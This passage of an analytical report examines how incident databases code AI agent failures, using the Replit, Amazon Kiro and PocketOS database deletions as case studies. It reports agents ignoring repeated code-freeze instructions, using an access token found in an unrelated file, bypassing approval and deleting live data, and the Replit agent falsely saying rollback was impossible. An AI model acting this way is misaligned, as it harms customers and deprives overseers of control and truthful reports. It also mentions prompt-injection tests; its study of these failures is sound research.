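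Roles can be unclear too. AIID lists the espionage group as the deployer, and the group also developed its own framework. A coder who started from either role could miss that the group was a customer in relation to Claude.

Hoffmann points out that many incidents fall between accidental and intentional, for example when a company ignores a harm it could easily have foreseen. She codes such cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. That is a sensible default for consistency, but it will not distinguish reckless companies from unlucky ones. A value for "foreseeable but not intended" would help, though coders would probably disagree about when to use it.

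We do not know how often coders disagree on these fields. Hoffmann reports no measure of agreement for the six mechanisms, and AIID's page on the MIT scheme gives none for entity, intent or timing. Kumar and colleagues had a second person review every AIR record, but the reviewer could see the existing labels, so the team rightly did not calculate a kappa.

They marked the causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records (23%). Hoffmann could not assign a similar share of her sample (24%) to either design or misuse. Neither figure measures disagreement, because two coders may agree that a case is unclear. But given how common unclear cases were in both samples, a test of the four fields should probably include many cases involving insiders, unidentified tools and laboratory demonstrations. If the sample were mostly wrongful arrests and car crashes, coders could agree almost perfectly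 about intent without having to decide whose intent it was.

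## How autonomous an agent was: Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Nobody intended harm and the system failed, so the incident is easy to classify as a "malfunction". The agent's level of autonomy is harder to classify because the main autonomy scales measure different things.

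### The deletion

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who run subscription software companies. On 12 July he began blogging about "vibe coding" with Replit, a service where a user describes an app in plain language and an agent writes, tests and publishes it. Within a week he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

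On 18 July the agent deleted the app's production database, the live copy that real users depend on. It held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, by SaaStr's own count. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change a live system, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after database queries came back empty. Coders should give this explanation little weight, because a language model generates a confession in the same way as any other reply, and another of the agent's replies was wrong. The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back because it had destroyed every version, but he tried a rollback on 19 July and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide had said that a rollback covers database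 changes.

SaaStr's account gives two more explanations. The app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, so the agent could reach live records while working on the code. The freeze was also only an instruction in the conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it. On 20 July the agent broke another freeze within seconds.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. He also announced separate development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database.

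Neither of the two large databases has an autonomy code for the Replit deletion. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* has only the automatic MIT codes, which list an AI as the cause and the intent as "unintentional". OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists the system's tasks as "content generation" and "interaction support/chatbots", which would equally fit a chatbot that only writes text. It also refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data a day later. OECD's entry for a similar deletion at another company, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has no autonomy value either.

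### Four scales

The table gives the Replit incident's code under four schemes. The author assigned the CSET and OECD values. Kumar and colleagues published the AIR value, and Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon published the fourth.

| Scheme | Levels, from least to most autonomous | Replit | What the scale measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, second edition | 3, 2, 1 | 1 (author's coding) | A person's oversight during the incident |
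| OECD reporting form | No-action, low-action, medium-action, high-action | High-action (author's coding) | The product's design |
| AIR | Assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous, fully autonomous | Semi-autonomous | The authority the agent exercised in the event |
| Carnegie Mellon | Low, high | High | A person's role at the moment of failure |

CSET classifies how autonomously the technology operated "at the time of the incident", according to the AI Incident Database. At level 3, the system makes suggestions and a person decides whether to follow them. At level 2, it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it in real time. At level 1, it acts with nobody overseeing it at that moment.

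Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours on the app, but he does not seem to have been watching when the agent deleted the data. In one post he raised the possibility that Replit had deleted the database since his last session, and Wang and colleagues write that he found out afterwards, so level 1 is the better code. If he had the session open and could have stopped the agent, the code should be 2.

The OECD's form, which Perset and colleagues designed, has an optional field for a system's "maximum autonomy level". Replit's agent could run commands on live data without approval, and users could not restrict it to planning, so "high-action" fits. Someone coding the incident could also defend "medium-action", which on the form means a human on the loop, because a user could watch the agent work.

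Rating autonomy by a product's design works badly when people can build many products on one model. In presenting its classification framework, the OECD (2022) rated the text generator GPT-3 as low in autonomy because a person has to do something with the text. But Wang and colleagues code as highly autonomous a bot running on GPT-3 that answered questions on Reddit for about a week before anyone noticed. The OECD's rating was reasonable for GPT-3 as a writing tool but did not apply to the bot.

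*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent has low autonomy on this scale if it must consult its user before every action.

AIR's coders record the highest level of independent action in the event itself, not the maximum the product advertises. Kumar and colleagues rate Replit's agent "semi-autonomous" because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but did so within a task that Lemkin gave it. They rate EchoLeak "assistant" because Copilot retrieved the malicious email only after its user asked for something. Their example of "fully autonomous" is a bot that chose and published posts in a continuous loop with nobody checking them.

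"Semi-autonomous" and "high" can therefore both describe the same event. The Carnegie Mellon scale has only two bands, so it puts Replit's agent and the posting bot in the same one.

The differences between the scales are clearer if the facts change slightly. These codings are all the author's own:

| Version of events | CSET | OECD | AIR | Carnegie Mellon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the data while nobody watches | 1 | High-action | Semi-autonomous | High |
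| Lemkin watches and could stop it | 2 | High-action | Semi-autonomous | High |
| Agent asks first and Lemkin approves | 3 | High-action, if the product can also act without asking | Approval-gated copilot | High |
| Agent writes the command and Lemkin runs it himself | 3 | High-action, if the product can also run commands | Assistant | Low |

If Lemkin had approved the deletion, the event would be at the least autonomous end of CSET's scale but in Carnegie Mellon's "high" band, which includes cases in which the agent leads and the user only approves. A researcher merging the two datasets would have to reread the incidents, because a conversion table can't resolve this difference.

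An incident database could record whether the product required approval for the action, whether anyone approved it, and whether anyone was watching who could have stopped the agent. In Replit's case, the product did not require approval, nobody approved the deletion, and apparently nobody was watching who could have stopped the agent. Coders could work out most of the codes in the table from facts like these, so the database would not have to be tied to one scale.

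Replit's main fix was to have its agent work on a development database, so that its commands no longer reach live data. None of the codes would reflect this change, because an agent can still run destructive commands there without asking. Permissions therefore need a separate field, although public sources seldom describe them.

### Why Carnegie Mellon used two bands

Wang and colleagues chose two bands of autonomy because incident reports rarely include the details required for more, such as whether an agent needed approval, ran in the background or kept working between sessions. The researchers could usually establish whether the user took part in each of the agent's contributions (low autonomy) or the agent took the lead and worked by itself between interactions with the user (high autonomy).

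The researchers started from 3,754 records in AIID and the AIAAIC Repository as of June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the repositories' "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in the title. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They excluded 255 of these: 135 did not involve a real agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the problem did not arise between the agent and the people around it. This left 695 incidents. Two of the researchers independently screened 50 candidates, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.85.

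The search missed a fair number of incidents. When the researchers screened a random 280 of the 2,775 records it had not retrieved, they found 23 that qualified. At that rate the search missed about 228 in total:

2,775 × 23/280 ≈ 228

The study therefore covers about three-quarters of the qualifying incidents in the two repositories. All 23 fitted the existing failure modes, so the missing incidents affect the counts more than the categories.

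The researchers revised the definitions of their 12 failure modes more than sixteen times. An incident can have several modes. Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents, a fifth of the total, and the kappas below measure their agreement.

| Failure mode | Incidents | At high autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **During the interaction** | | | |
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 | 0.93 |
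| Unclear provenance | 224 | 40 | 0.92 |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 0.85 |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 36 | 0.85 |
| Boundary violation | 261 | 91 | 0.89 |
| **When something goes wrong** | | | |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 | 0.80 |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 54 | 0.91 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 | 0.91 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | 0.79 |
| **Over time** | | | |
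| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 | 0.89 |
| Emotional and cognitive dependency | 54 | 5 | 0.81 |

Wang and colleagues cite Replit as one example of insufficient control, which means that users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain an agent. They argue that an agent weighs a prohibition typed into a prompt against its other instructions, so it can still disobey the prohibition. The second broken freeze fits that description well.

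The coders agreed more on autonomy than on any failure mode, with a kappa of 0.95. If the double-coded incidents had the same mix as the whole set (65% low and 35% high), the coders disagreed on only about three of the 139. This is good evidence that people can apply the two bands consistently, but not that they could apply AIR's four levels or CSET's three, which require details that the two bands leave out. Both coders had helped write the definitions, so outsiders might agree less often.

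The trade-off for this reliability is that the high band combines very different situations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it includes both cases where a user approves a plan in advance and cases where a user only sees a summary afterwards, although the first user could have prevented the failure.

They also draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. The incidents span 2016 to 2026 and the high-autonomy ones are mostly recent, so comparing the autonomy bands also means comparing older products with newer ones. Still, it makes sense that 54 of the 60 cases of "no timely intervention" are at high autonomy, because an agent can finish a series of actions before its user can react.

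### How AIR collects and codes its records

AIR has four autonomy levels and stricter rules of evidence than AIID. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates, which left 487 records after they merged duplicates. Each record must have a source that the team could retrieve and a verbatim quotation establishing the event or the flaw. The team set aside another 52 leads that had no retrievable source. They did not independently check whether the quoted claims were true.

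The catalogue includes generative AI and physical systems such as self-driving cars, but excludes deepfakes and ordinary text-only jailbreaks. One record can cover a single deletion or a campaign with thousands of victims, so the number of records does not measure how many people were harmed.

Every record has one of four causal roles. The agent itself acted in 380 records, and the AI was the target in 69. In 36, a person acted on the AI's output, as a lawyer does by filing invented citations. The remaining 2 involved only eliciting a response from a model. The main result is that realized harm occurred in 33% of the records in which the agent acted. This changed only slightly, to 32%, when Kumar and colleagues left out the 113 records with a debatable role. The figure fell to 27% when they assigned the debatable records in the way that lowered it most, and rose to 42% when they assigned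 them in the way that raised it most.

A separate field records how each event became public:

| Disclosure class | Meaning | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | Someone observed a real attack or attempt | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure | The system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | Someone reported a flaw in a released product | 199 | 2 |
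| Research demonstration | Researchers showed what was possible | 86 | 3 |

AIR also records the deployment surface, which it calls the "attack surface". There are twelve values, and a record can have several:

- assistants and agents: enterprise assistant, consumer chatbot, coding agent, browser agent, computer-use agent;
- components: MCP server (which connects a model to outside tools), agent framework, skill or plugin, memory store;
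- broader settings: multi-agent system, autonomous operations, other.

The grouping is the author's own, and it shows that the list of surfaces mixes products with their parts. An incident in which a coding agent fails because of a faulty plugin can have both values, so adding up the totals for each surface would count it twice. Separate fields for the product and the component that failed would be cleaner. Even so, "coding agent" is far more informative about Replit than the OECD's "content generation".

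The field can also help reveal gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared AIR with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Of the twelve surfaces, the tests cover only enterprise assistants, browser agents and coding agents. Every test also involves an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database during a freeze. AIR has 92 records of failures with no attacker.

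AIR's labels have weaker support than the Carnegie Mellon codes. No second coder labelled the incidents independently, so nobody knows how often two coders would agree on "semi-autonomous". The team's employer also sells security products for agents and could benefit if agents look dangerous. Kumar and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest and warn readers not to use the catalogue to estimate risk or rank companies.

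### Why rising shares do not show that autonomy causes harm

That warning matters most for AIR's autonomy figures. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, realized harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants and the same share of those about approval-gated copilots. The share rises to 24% when the system was semi-autonomous and 54% when it was fully autonomous. It would be easy to conclude that greater autonomy makes harm almost seven times as likely. The breakdown by disclosure class suggests another explanation:

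| Records with realized harm | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| **All** | **7 of 83 (8%)** | **2 of 25 (8%)** | **40 of 169 (24%)** | **32 of 59 (54%)** |

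Harm occurred in nearly all of the field events in the top two rows, but in almost none of the records in the next two, which are mostly flaws that researchers found and reported. Field events make up 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for approval-gated copilots, 31% for semi-autonomous systems and 56% for fully autonomous ones. These percentages are close to the shares of records with harm, so the apparent effect of autonomy mostly reflects the proportion of field events at each level.

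Among the field events, the share with harm did not rise steadily with autonomy. Harm occurred in 6 of 7 events involving assistants, 2 of 2 involving approval-gated copilots, 40 of 52 involving semi-autonomous systems and 30 of 33 involving fully autonomous ones.

Direct standardisation makes the same comparison in a single figure for each level. It asks what the harm share would be if every autonomy level had the same mix of disclosure classes:

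Sₐ = Σ w_c × r_ac

Here r_ac is the share of records with realized harm at autonomy level a in disclosure class c, and w_c is that class's share of the whole catalogue. For approval-gated copilots, harm occurred in every field event in the table and in none of the other records. The adjusted share is therefore the proportion of all catalogue records that are field events, (110 + 92) / 487, or about 41%.

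Kumar and colleagues applied this method to all 487 records and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, from least to most autonomous. Most of the difference disappears, and semi-autonomous systems now have the lowest share. These figures are not reliable estimates either, because the one for approval-gated copilots depends on only three field events.

The share of records with realized harm also depends on who publishes, so it can rise without agents becoming more dangerous. One research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Leaving that site out raises the share from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

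This does not show that autonomy is harmless. Field events tend to become public because something went wrong, so harm will be common among them at every level of autonomy, even if autonomous agents fail far more often per task. AIR has no count of the tasks that agents completed without trouble. Its autonomy label also describes what the agent did in the event, so an agent that had broad freedom but used little of it gets a low label. To compare risks, a researcher would need to know how much freedom each agent had beforehand.

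An experiment would be more informative. Wang and colleagues suggest holding the model and task fixed, varying how the agent is set up, and checking whether a user could have noticed, stopped and undone each failure. A company such as Replit could also count harmful actions per thousand tasks, with and without an approval step. It would have to assign the approval step at random, because if users chose for themselves, cautious users would be more likely to choose it and might also keep better backups.

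## Who or what caused it: the Amazon Kiro outage

Amazon blamed "user error" for an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, that involved its coding agent Kiro. Replit's chief executive, by contrast, confirmed that the company's agent had deleted a customer's data. Amazon built Kiro, employed the person using it and ran the service that failed, so the dispute is about which part of Amazon's own operation was at fault.

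In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire, a technology news site. It affected Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, in mainland China. Wang and colleagues add that Kiro had been assigned to fix a bug and had inherited an engineer's elevated access.

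### Two accounts of one outage

Amazon answered with a public post. The table compares it, and the company's other statements to the press, with the press account.

| Point | Press account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | One AWS system, mainly in China | Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief"; no figure |
| What Kiro did | Deleted and recreated the environment | Not addressed in the post |
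| Cause | Engineers let an agent act without intervention | A misconfigured role |
| Part played by AI | Central | A "coincidence" |
| Second outage | Another AI tool disrupted production | Happened outside AWS |

A role here is a set of permissions that a person or program can use. The word "coincidence" comes from Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

The two accounts directly contradict each other only about the second outage. According to The Decoder, several employees said that outage involved a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

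The two accounts of the December outage differ mostly in which fact they call the cause. Both include an engineer with too much access. Amazon's post neither confirms nor denies the deletion, so anyone classifying the incident should mark the deletion as "reported, not denied".

Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permissions. The employees were anonymous, so their motives are hard to judge. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

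### Five candidate causes

The two accounts suggest at least five possible causes, each of which would need different evidence.

| Candidate cause | Evidence that would establish it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose to delete the environment | Prompts, reasoning and commands; reruns of the same model on the same task | Amazon; possibly the model's developer |
| Kiro's scaffold used the engineer's full access and let the deletion through | Kiro's version, settings and permission checks | Amazon, as Kiro's builder |
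| AWS's access policy was too broad | The role's permissions that day and who had set them | AWS |
| The engineer delegated too much | The instructions, the session record and an interview | The engineer and AWS |
| Nobody reviewed the change | Approval rules and approval logs | AWS |

Amazon has confirmed only the misconfigured access. It probably holds most of the other evidence, but even its logs may not show whether the agent or the engineer issued a command. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns customers that an agent assuming a user's role gets all of that user's permissions and "collapses the audit trail". If Kiro worked this way, the access log would record the deletion of the environment under the engineer's role. An investigator would need Kiro's session log to see where the command came from.

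AWS has since previewed a service that gives each agent its own identity, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (December 2026). That should make such logs clearer, but an agent can still have too much access.

It is also unclear why the usual review did not happen. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, Gizmodo reports, but this time it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro "bypassed" the approval, which could mean that the agent found a way around the rule or that the rule did not apply to that engineer's role. Amazon afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which makes the second reading somewhat more likely.

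### Developer, builder, deployer and user

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists AWS, Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer as both developers and deployers, though Kiro and Cost Explorer are products. It also lists Cost Explorer among the implicated AI systems, although its only role in the outage was as the service that went down.

Four separate fields describe the case better. The application builder makes the product around the model, including the scaffold. The deployer sets the agent's access and oversight, and the user gives the agent a task.

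| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| **AIID's fields** | |
| Developer | AWS; Kiro; AWS Cost Explorer |
| Deployer | AWS; Kiro; AWS Cost Explorer |
| **Separate fields** | |
| Model developer | Not publicly identified |
| Application builder | Amazon |
| Deployer | AWS |
| User | Unnamed AWS engineer |

Entering Amazon as the model developer too would be a guess. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, wrote in August 2026 that Kiro's products use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several other developers, but this does not show which model Kiro used in December 2025. If it was an open-weight model, the record might also need to name a fine-tuner and a host.

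Because Amazon filled several roles in the Kiro outage, calling it "user error" only moves responsibility from one part of the company to another. The user was an employee working with permissions that Amazon had configured. In the Replit incident, the user was a customer, so blaming him would have moved responsibility outside the company.

Outsiders also have less evidence about this outage than about the Replit incident, where Jason Lemkin could publish his own conversation with the agent. Cost Explorer's customers had no such conversation with Kiro.

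Separate fields for each role are useful even if "Amazon" appears in several of them, because each role has its own remedies. Peer review, a deployer's remedy, protects AWS but not other companies that use Kiro, unless Amazon also changed the product. A tally of incidents by company should include this one only once, even if several fields name Amazon.

### The Ezell framework

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a method for finding the causes of such incidents. They draw on accident investigation in aviation, where one standard scheme covers unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision and the organisation. Their own framework has three categories:

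- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold.
- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular deployment. They include the task, the tools and the information available to the agent.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action properly.

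Cognitive errors come last in the chain and arise from the other two kinds of factor. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

To find out which factors apply, they ask for three kinds of information. Activity logs contain the prompts, the model's written reasoning, its actions, and each scaffold component's inputs and outputs. System documentation identifies the exact version and any recent changes. Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and its state before and after the incident. Incident reports would include redacted logs, and developers and deployers would keep the full logs for investigators.

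Scaffold logs help identify only system factors, and a user's prompt helps identify only contextual ones. The model's written reasoning can help identify factors in all three categories, although it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, listing what public sources supported and what investigators would still need. The same exercise for Kiro gives the following:

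- **System:** The scaffold apparently let a destructive change through. Its logs and version history would show whether it had a check that failed or no check at all.
- **Contextual:** Kiro had more access than its task required, a problem that the framework lists under tools. Amazon's "misconfigured role" supports this. The instructions may also have been vague, which only the prompt would show.
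- **Cognitive:** Kiro may not have recognised that customers depended on the environment. Or it may have recognised this and still judged deletion to be the best option. Rebuilding from scratch is a normal way to repair a broken test environment, so the first explanation is plausible, and the reasoning log might settle the question.

The missing review fits the framework poorly. The aviation scheme has levels for supervision and the organisation, but these three categories centre on the agent. A coder would have to enter AWS's approval rules as context, the same category as an unreliable web page. Ezell and colleagues accept that categories overlap and advise choosing whichever best helps to find a fix.

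A bigger obstacle is that public sources rarely contain this information. In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues could not establish from the sources how safeguards had performed in 390 of 487 records (80%), and tool access is unknown in all of them. Companies may also delete logs. Anthropic, for example, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues. The press reported the Kiro outage about two months after it happened, so under a similar policy an outside investigator would have found logs only if someone had deliberately saved them.

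### Changing one layer at a time

Better logs would show what happened, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a cause. One test is to ask whether the outage would still have happened if a single layer had been different and the rest the same. The answers below rely on the press account being correct.

| Single change | Would the outage still have occurred? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
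| The model prefers a smaller repair | Probably not | Kiro would not have deleted the environment |
| The scaffold gives Kiro narrower credentials | No, if they exclude deletion | The command would have failed |
| The engineer's role excludes deletion | No | The command would have failed |
| The engineer checks each command first | Perhaps not | The engineer might have approved it |
| A second engineer must approve the change | Probably not | A reviewer could also miss the danger |

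The change to the scaffold is technically feasible, at least on AWS's own platform for agents. AWS says an agent there can obtain temporary credentials with fewer permissions than its usual role.

Several of these layers can be necessary at once. In the simplest case, the outage happens only if all five fail:

O = M × S × A × D × R

The model's decision, the scaffold, the access policy, the engineer's delegation and the review all failed. If any one of these five layers had held, the outage would not have happened. By this test, each layer accounts for 100% of the outage, and the five add up to 500%.

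Uncertainty doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that a narrower role had a 95% chance of preventing the outage, a second reviewer 80% and a different model 60%. These invented figures add up to 235%, but the three changes overlap. If they worked independently, all three together would have prevented the outage with a probability of

1 − (0.05 × 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.996

Shares can also add up to less than 100%. Suppose the engineer would have deleted the environment by hand if Kiro had not. Then changing only the model or only the engineer's judgement would not have prevented the deletion. Each would get a share of zero, although the deletion had to come from one of them.

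This possibility matters for Amazon's defence that the same issue could arise with any developer tool or manual action. That is surely true of outages in general, but it does not show that Kiro made no difference to this one. To support the word "coincidence", Amazon would need evidence that the engineer would probably have deleted the environment without Kiro, and its post contains none.

The test is limited because layers affect one another, so changing one while holding the others fixed is artificial. Wang and colleagues point out that the same model can fail differently on the same task if its configuration changes. An engineer who knows a colleague will check the work may also delegate more.

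The outage also had endless necessary conditions. One is that Amazon built Cost Explorer in the first place. A database should list only the conditions that a particular party could reasonably have changed beforehand.

### One root cause or several

Three sources each give a different cause for the outage. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) attributes it to the AI system's "malfunction". The automatic MIT classification in AIID lists the main cause as "AI". Amazon blames "user error". All three are compatible with the same facts, so a researcher who knew only one would learn little about how to prevent another outage.

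The OECD's automated summary also calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", although the engineers had reportedly allowed them, and it attributes both reported outages to Kiro.

A single root-cause field does have advantages. The counts for each cause add up to the number of incidents, and coders have to choose one cause instead of listing every candidate. When coders can list several causes, they may add guesses, as they did with GMF's failure causes.

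But a field that allows only one cause can determine whether a case counts as an AI incident. In March 2026 Amazon responded to reports about separate outages on its shopping site. In one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. If a coder entered "human error" as the only cause, the data would omit the AI tool's bad advice. A list of causes could include the advice, the outdated wiki, the engineer's reliance on the tool and the systems that let the error spread.

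Several contributing causes are therefore the better choice, provided that each has a confidence mark and a source. GMF's "known" and "potential" are a good start, but a middle value is useful for claims that the press has reported and nobody has confirmed. For the Kiro outage the list would be:

| Contributing cause | Confidence | Basis | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access was too broad | Confirmed | Amazon's post | Deployer |
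| Nobody else approved the change | Reported | Press account; later peer-review rule | Deployer |
| The engineers let Kiro act without intervention | Reported | A senior AWS employee | User and deployer |
| Kiro chose to delete the environment | Reported, not denied | Four unnamed sources | Model developer and application builder |
| The scaffold lacked an effective check | Possible | Inference from the deletion | Application builder |

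The marks describe the evidence for each cause, not its share of the blame. Broad access is listed first because Amazon admitted it, but a company may admit the least embarrassing cause first. Analysts can count the incidents involving each cause, but they should not add the counts for different causes together.

Database maintainers who still want a root-cause field can make it optional and record who made the judgement, as in "user error, according to Amazon".

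## Actions, permissions and reversibility: the PocketOS deletion

Amazon admitted that Kiro had too much access but did not publish the agent's permissions or the commands it ran. Both are public for a similar deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database in about nine seconds.

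### From a credential error to a missing database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave an account a little over 30 hours after the deletion. Railway, which hosted the database, published its own, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Neither includes a statement from Cursor about what happened. Together they give this sequence:

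| Step | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task given | Routine work in staging, a test copy of the system | Crane |
| Obstacle met | Two credentials did not match | Crane |
| Credential found | The agent found an access token in an unrelated file | Crane; Abdelwahab confirms that the token was on the user's machine |
| Command sent | One request to delete a storage volume | Both |
| Effect | The production database disappeared, and so did its backups | Both |
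| Discovery | Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes | Crane |
| Recovery | PocketOS restored an old backup; Railway later recovered the data | Crane; Abdelwahab |

An access token is a string of characters that authorises whoever sends it. PocketOS had created this one to add and remove web domains, but it had access to the whole account, the broadest level Railway offers. Crane says Railway gave no warning during set-up that the token could also delete databases, and Abdelwahab agrees that the process did not make the choice of access level clear.

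Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. According to Abdelwahab, customers could limit a token to a single project and even a single environment. A token limited to staging presumably could not have deleted the production volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Coders should treat this explanation as cautiously as the Replit agent's claim that it panicked.

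### What could be undone, and what was

"Reversible" can mean that the system has an undo function, that somebody got the data back, or that nobody was worse off in the end. The PocketOS deletion was reversible only in the second sense, so a single field for reversibility would be misleading.

When a person deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it. The agent instead used the API, the interface for programs, where a deletion took effect immediately and had no undo.

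Getting the data back took longer than some reports suggest. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, which let its customers work again but without any recent bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. It eventually did, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that Railway restored the data from separate disaster backups in about an hour, but that can only be how long the restoration itself took. Railway (2026) linked to Abdelwahab's post in its 1 May list of product changes, so the data came back between 30 hours and a week after the deletion.

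Recovering the database did not undo all the harm. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Someone probably also had to merge the recovered database with the bookings made in the meantime.

Another Railway customer lost a volume through the same API command on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, a Railway employee said such deletions were permanent and the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. It is unclear whether Railway could have used disaster backups in this case too, or whether the publicity around PocketOS made a difference. A coder who relied on the company's documentation would have marked both deletions as irreversible.

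Recovery fields in incident records also need dates. The OECD's entry on PocketOS, dated 27 April, mentions "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage but not the recovery. The outage figure looks wrong even as of that date, because Crane's customers were already working from the old backup when he published his account of the 30 hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* mentions the recovery, but the headlines of its three reports describe only the deletion.

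Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay, Tom's Hardware reported. A coder should record the new delay as a response and leave the value for technical reversibility unchanged.

### Permissions, checkpoints and time to intervene

An incident database needs more than one field for permission. The token in the PocketOS case was intended for managing domains, but it granted access to the whole account, and the agent used it to delete a production volume. If a database recorded only how the agent used the token, readers could not tell whether the agent had bypassed a restriction or no restriction existed.

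How the agent got the token also matters. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to record whether an agent needed no credentials, received them from the user or developer, or created its own account. None of these quite fits PocketOS, because the agent found the token in a file rather than being given it. Kiro, by contrast, reportedly worked with an engineer's access. A "found in a file" category would be useful because it suggests a different remedy, which is to keep long-lived tokens off developers' machines. Railway says its newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens and stores none on the user's disk.

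A yes-or-no field for approval checkpoints would also lose information. Wang and colleagues describe four ways a checkpoint can fail: the agent skips it, it does not cover the operation that matters, the agent inherits the approval rights of the person it was meant to check, or people start approving everything. These would make good values for the field, along with "worked" and "not reported". In the PocketOS case, the checkpoint did not cover the operation that mattered, because the API request needed no confirmation. Wang and colleagues classify Kiro as a case of inherited approval rights.

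Crane also quotes Cursor documentation that describes guardrails against destructive commands, and says that PocketOS's own project rules contained safety instructions. Neither account explains why Cursor's guardrails did not stop the request. That failure is separate from the missing confirmation in Railway's API.

A checkpoint field should state who can satisfy the check. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving a text message. An agent that can send a deletion request can probably also type a name, so the text message is the better safeguard, as long as the agent cannot access the phone.

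The number of steps the agent took after the last human input is unknown. Crane's account implies at least two, the search for a token and the deletion, but there may have been many more. Cursor's logs could be used to determine the number.

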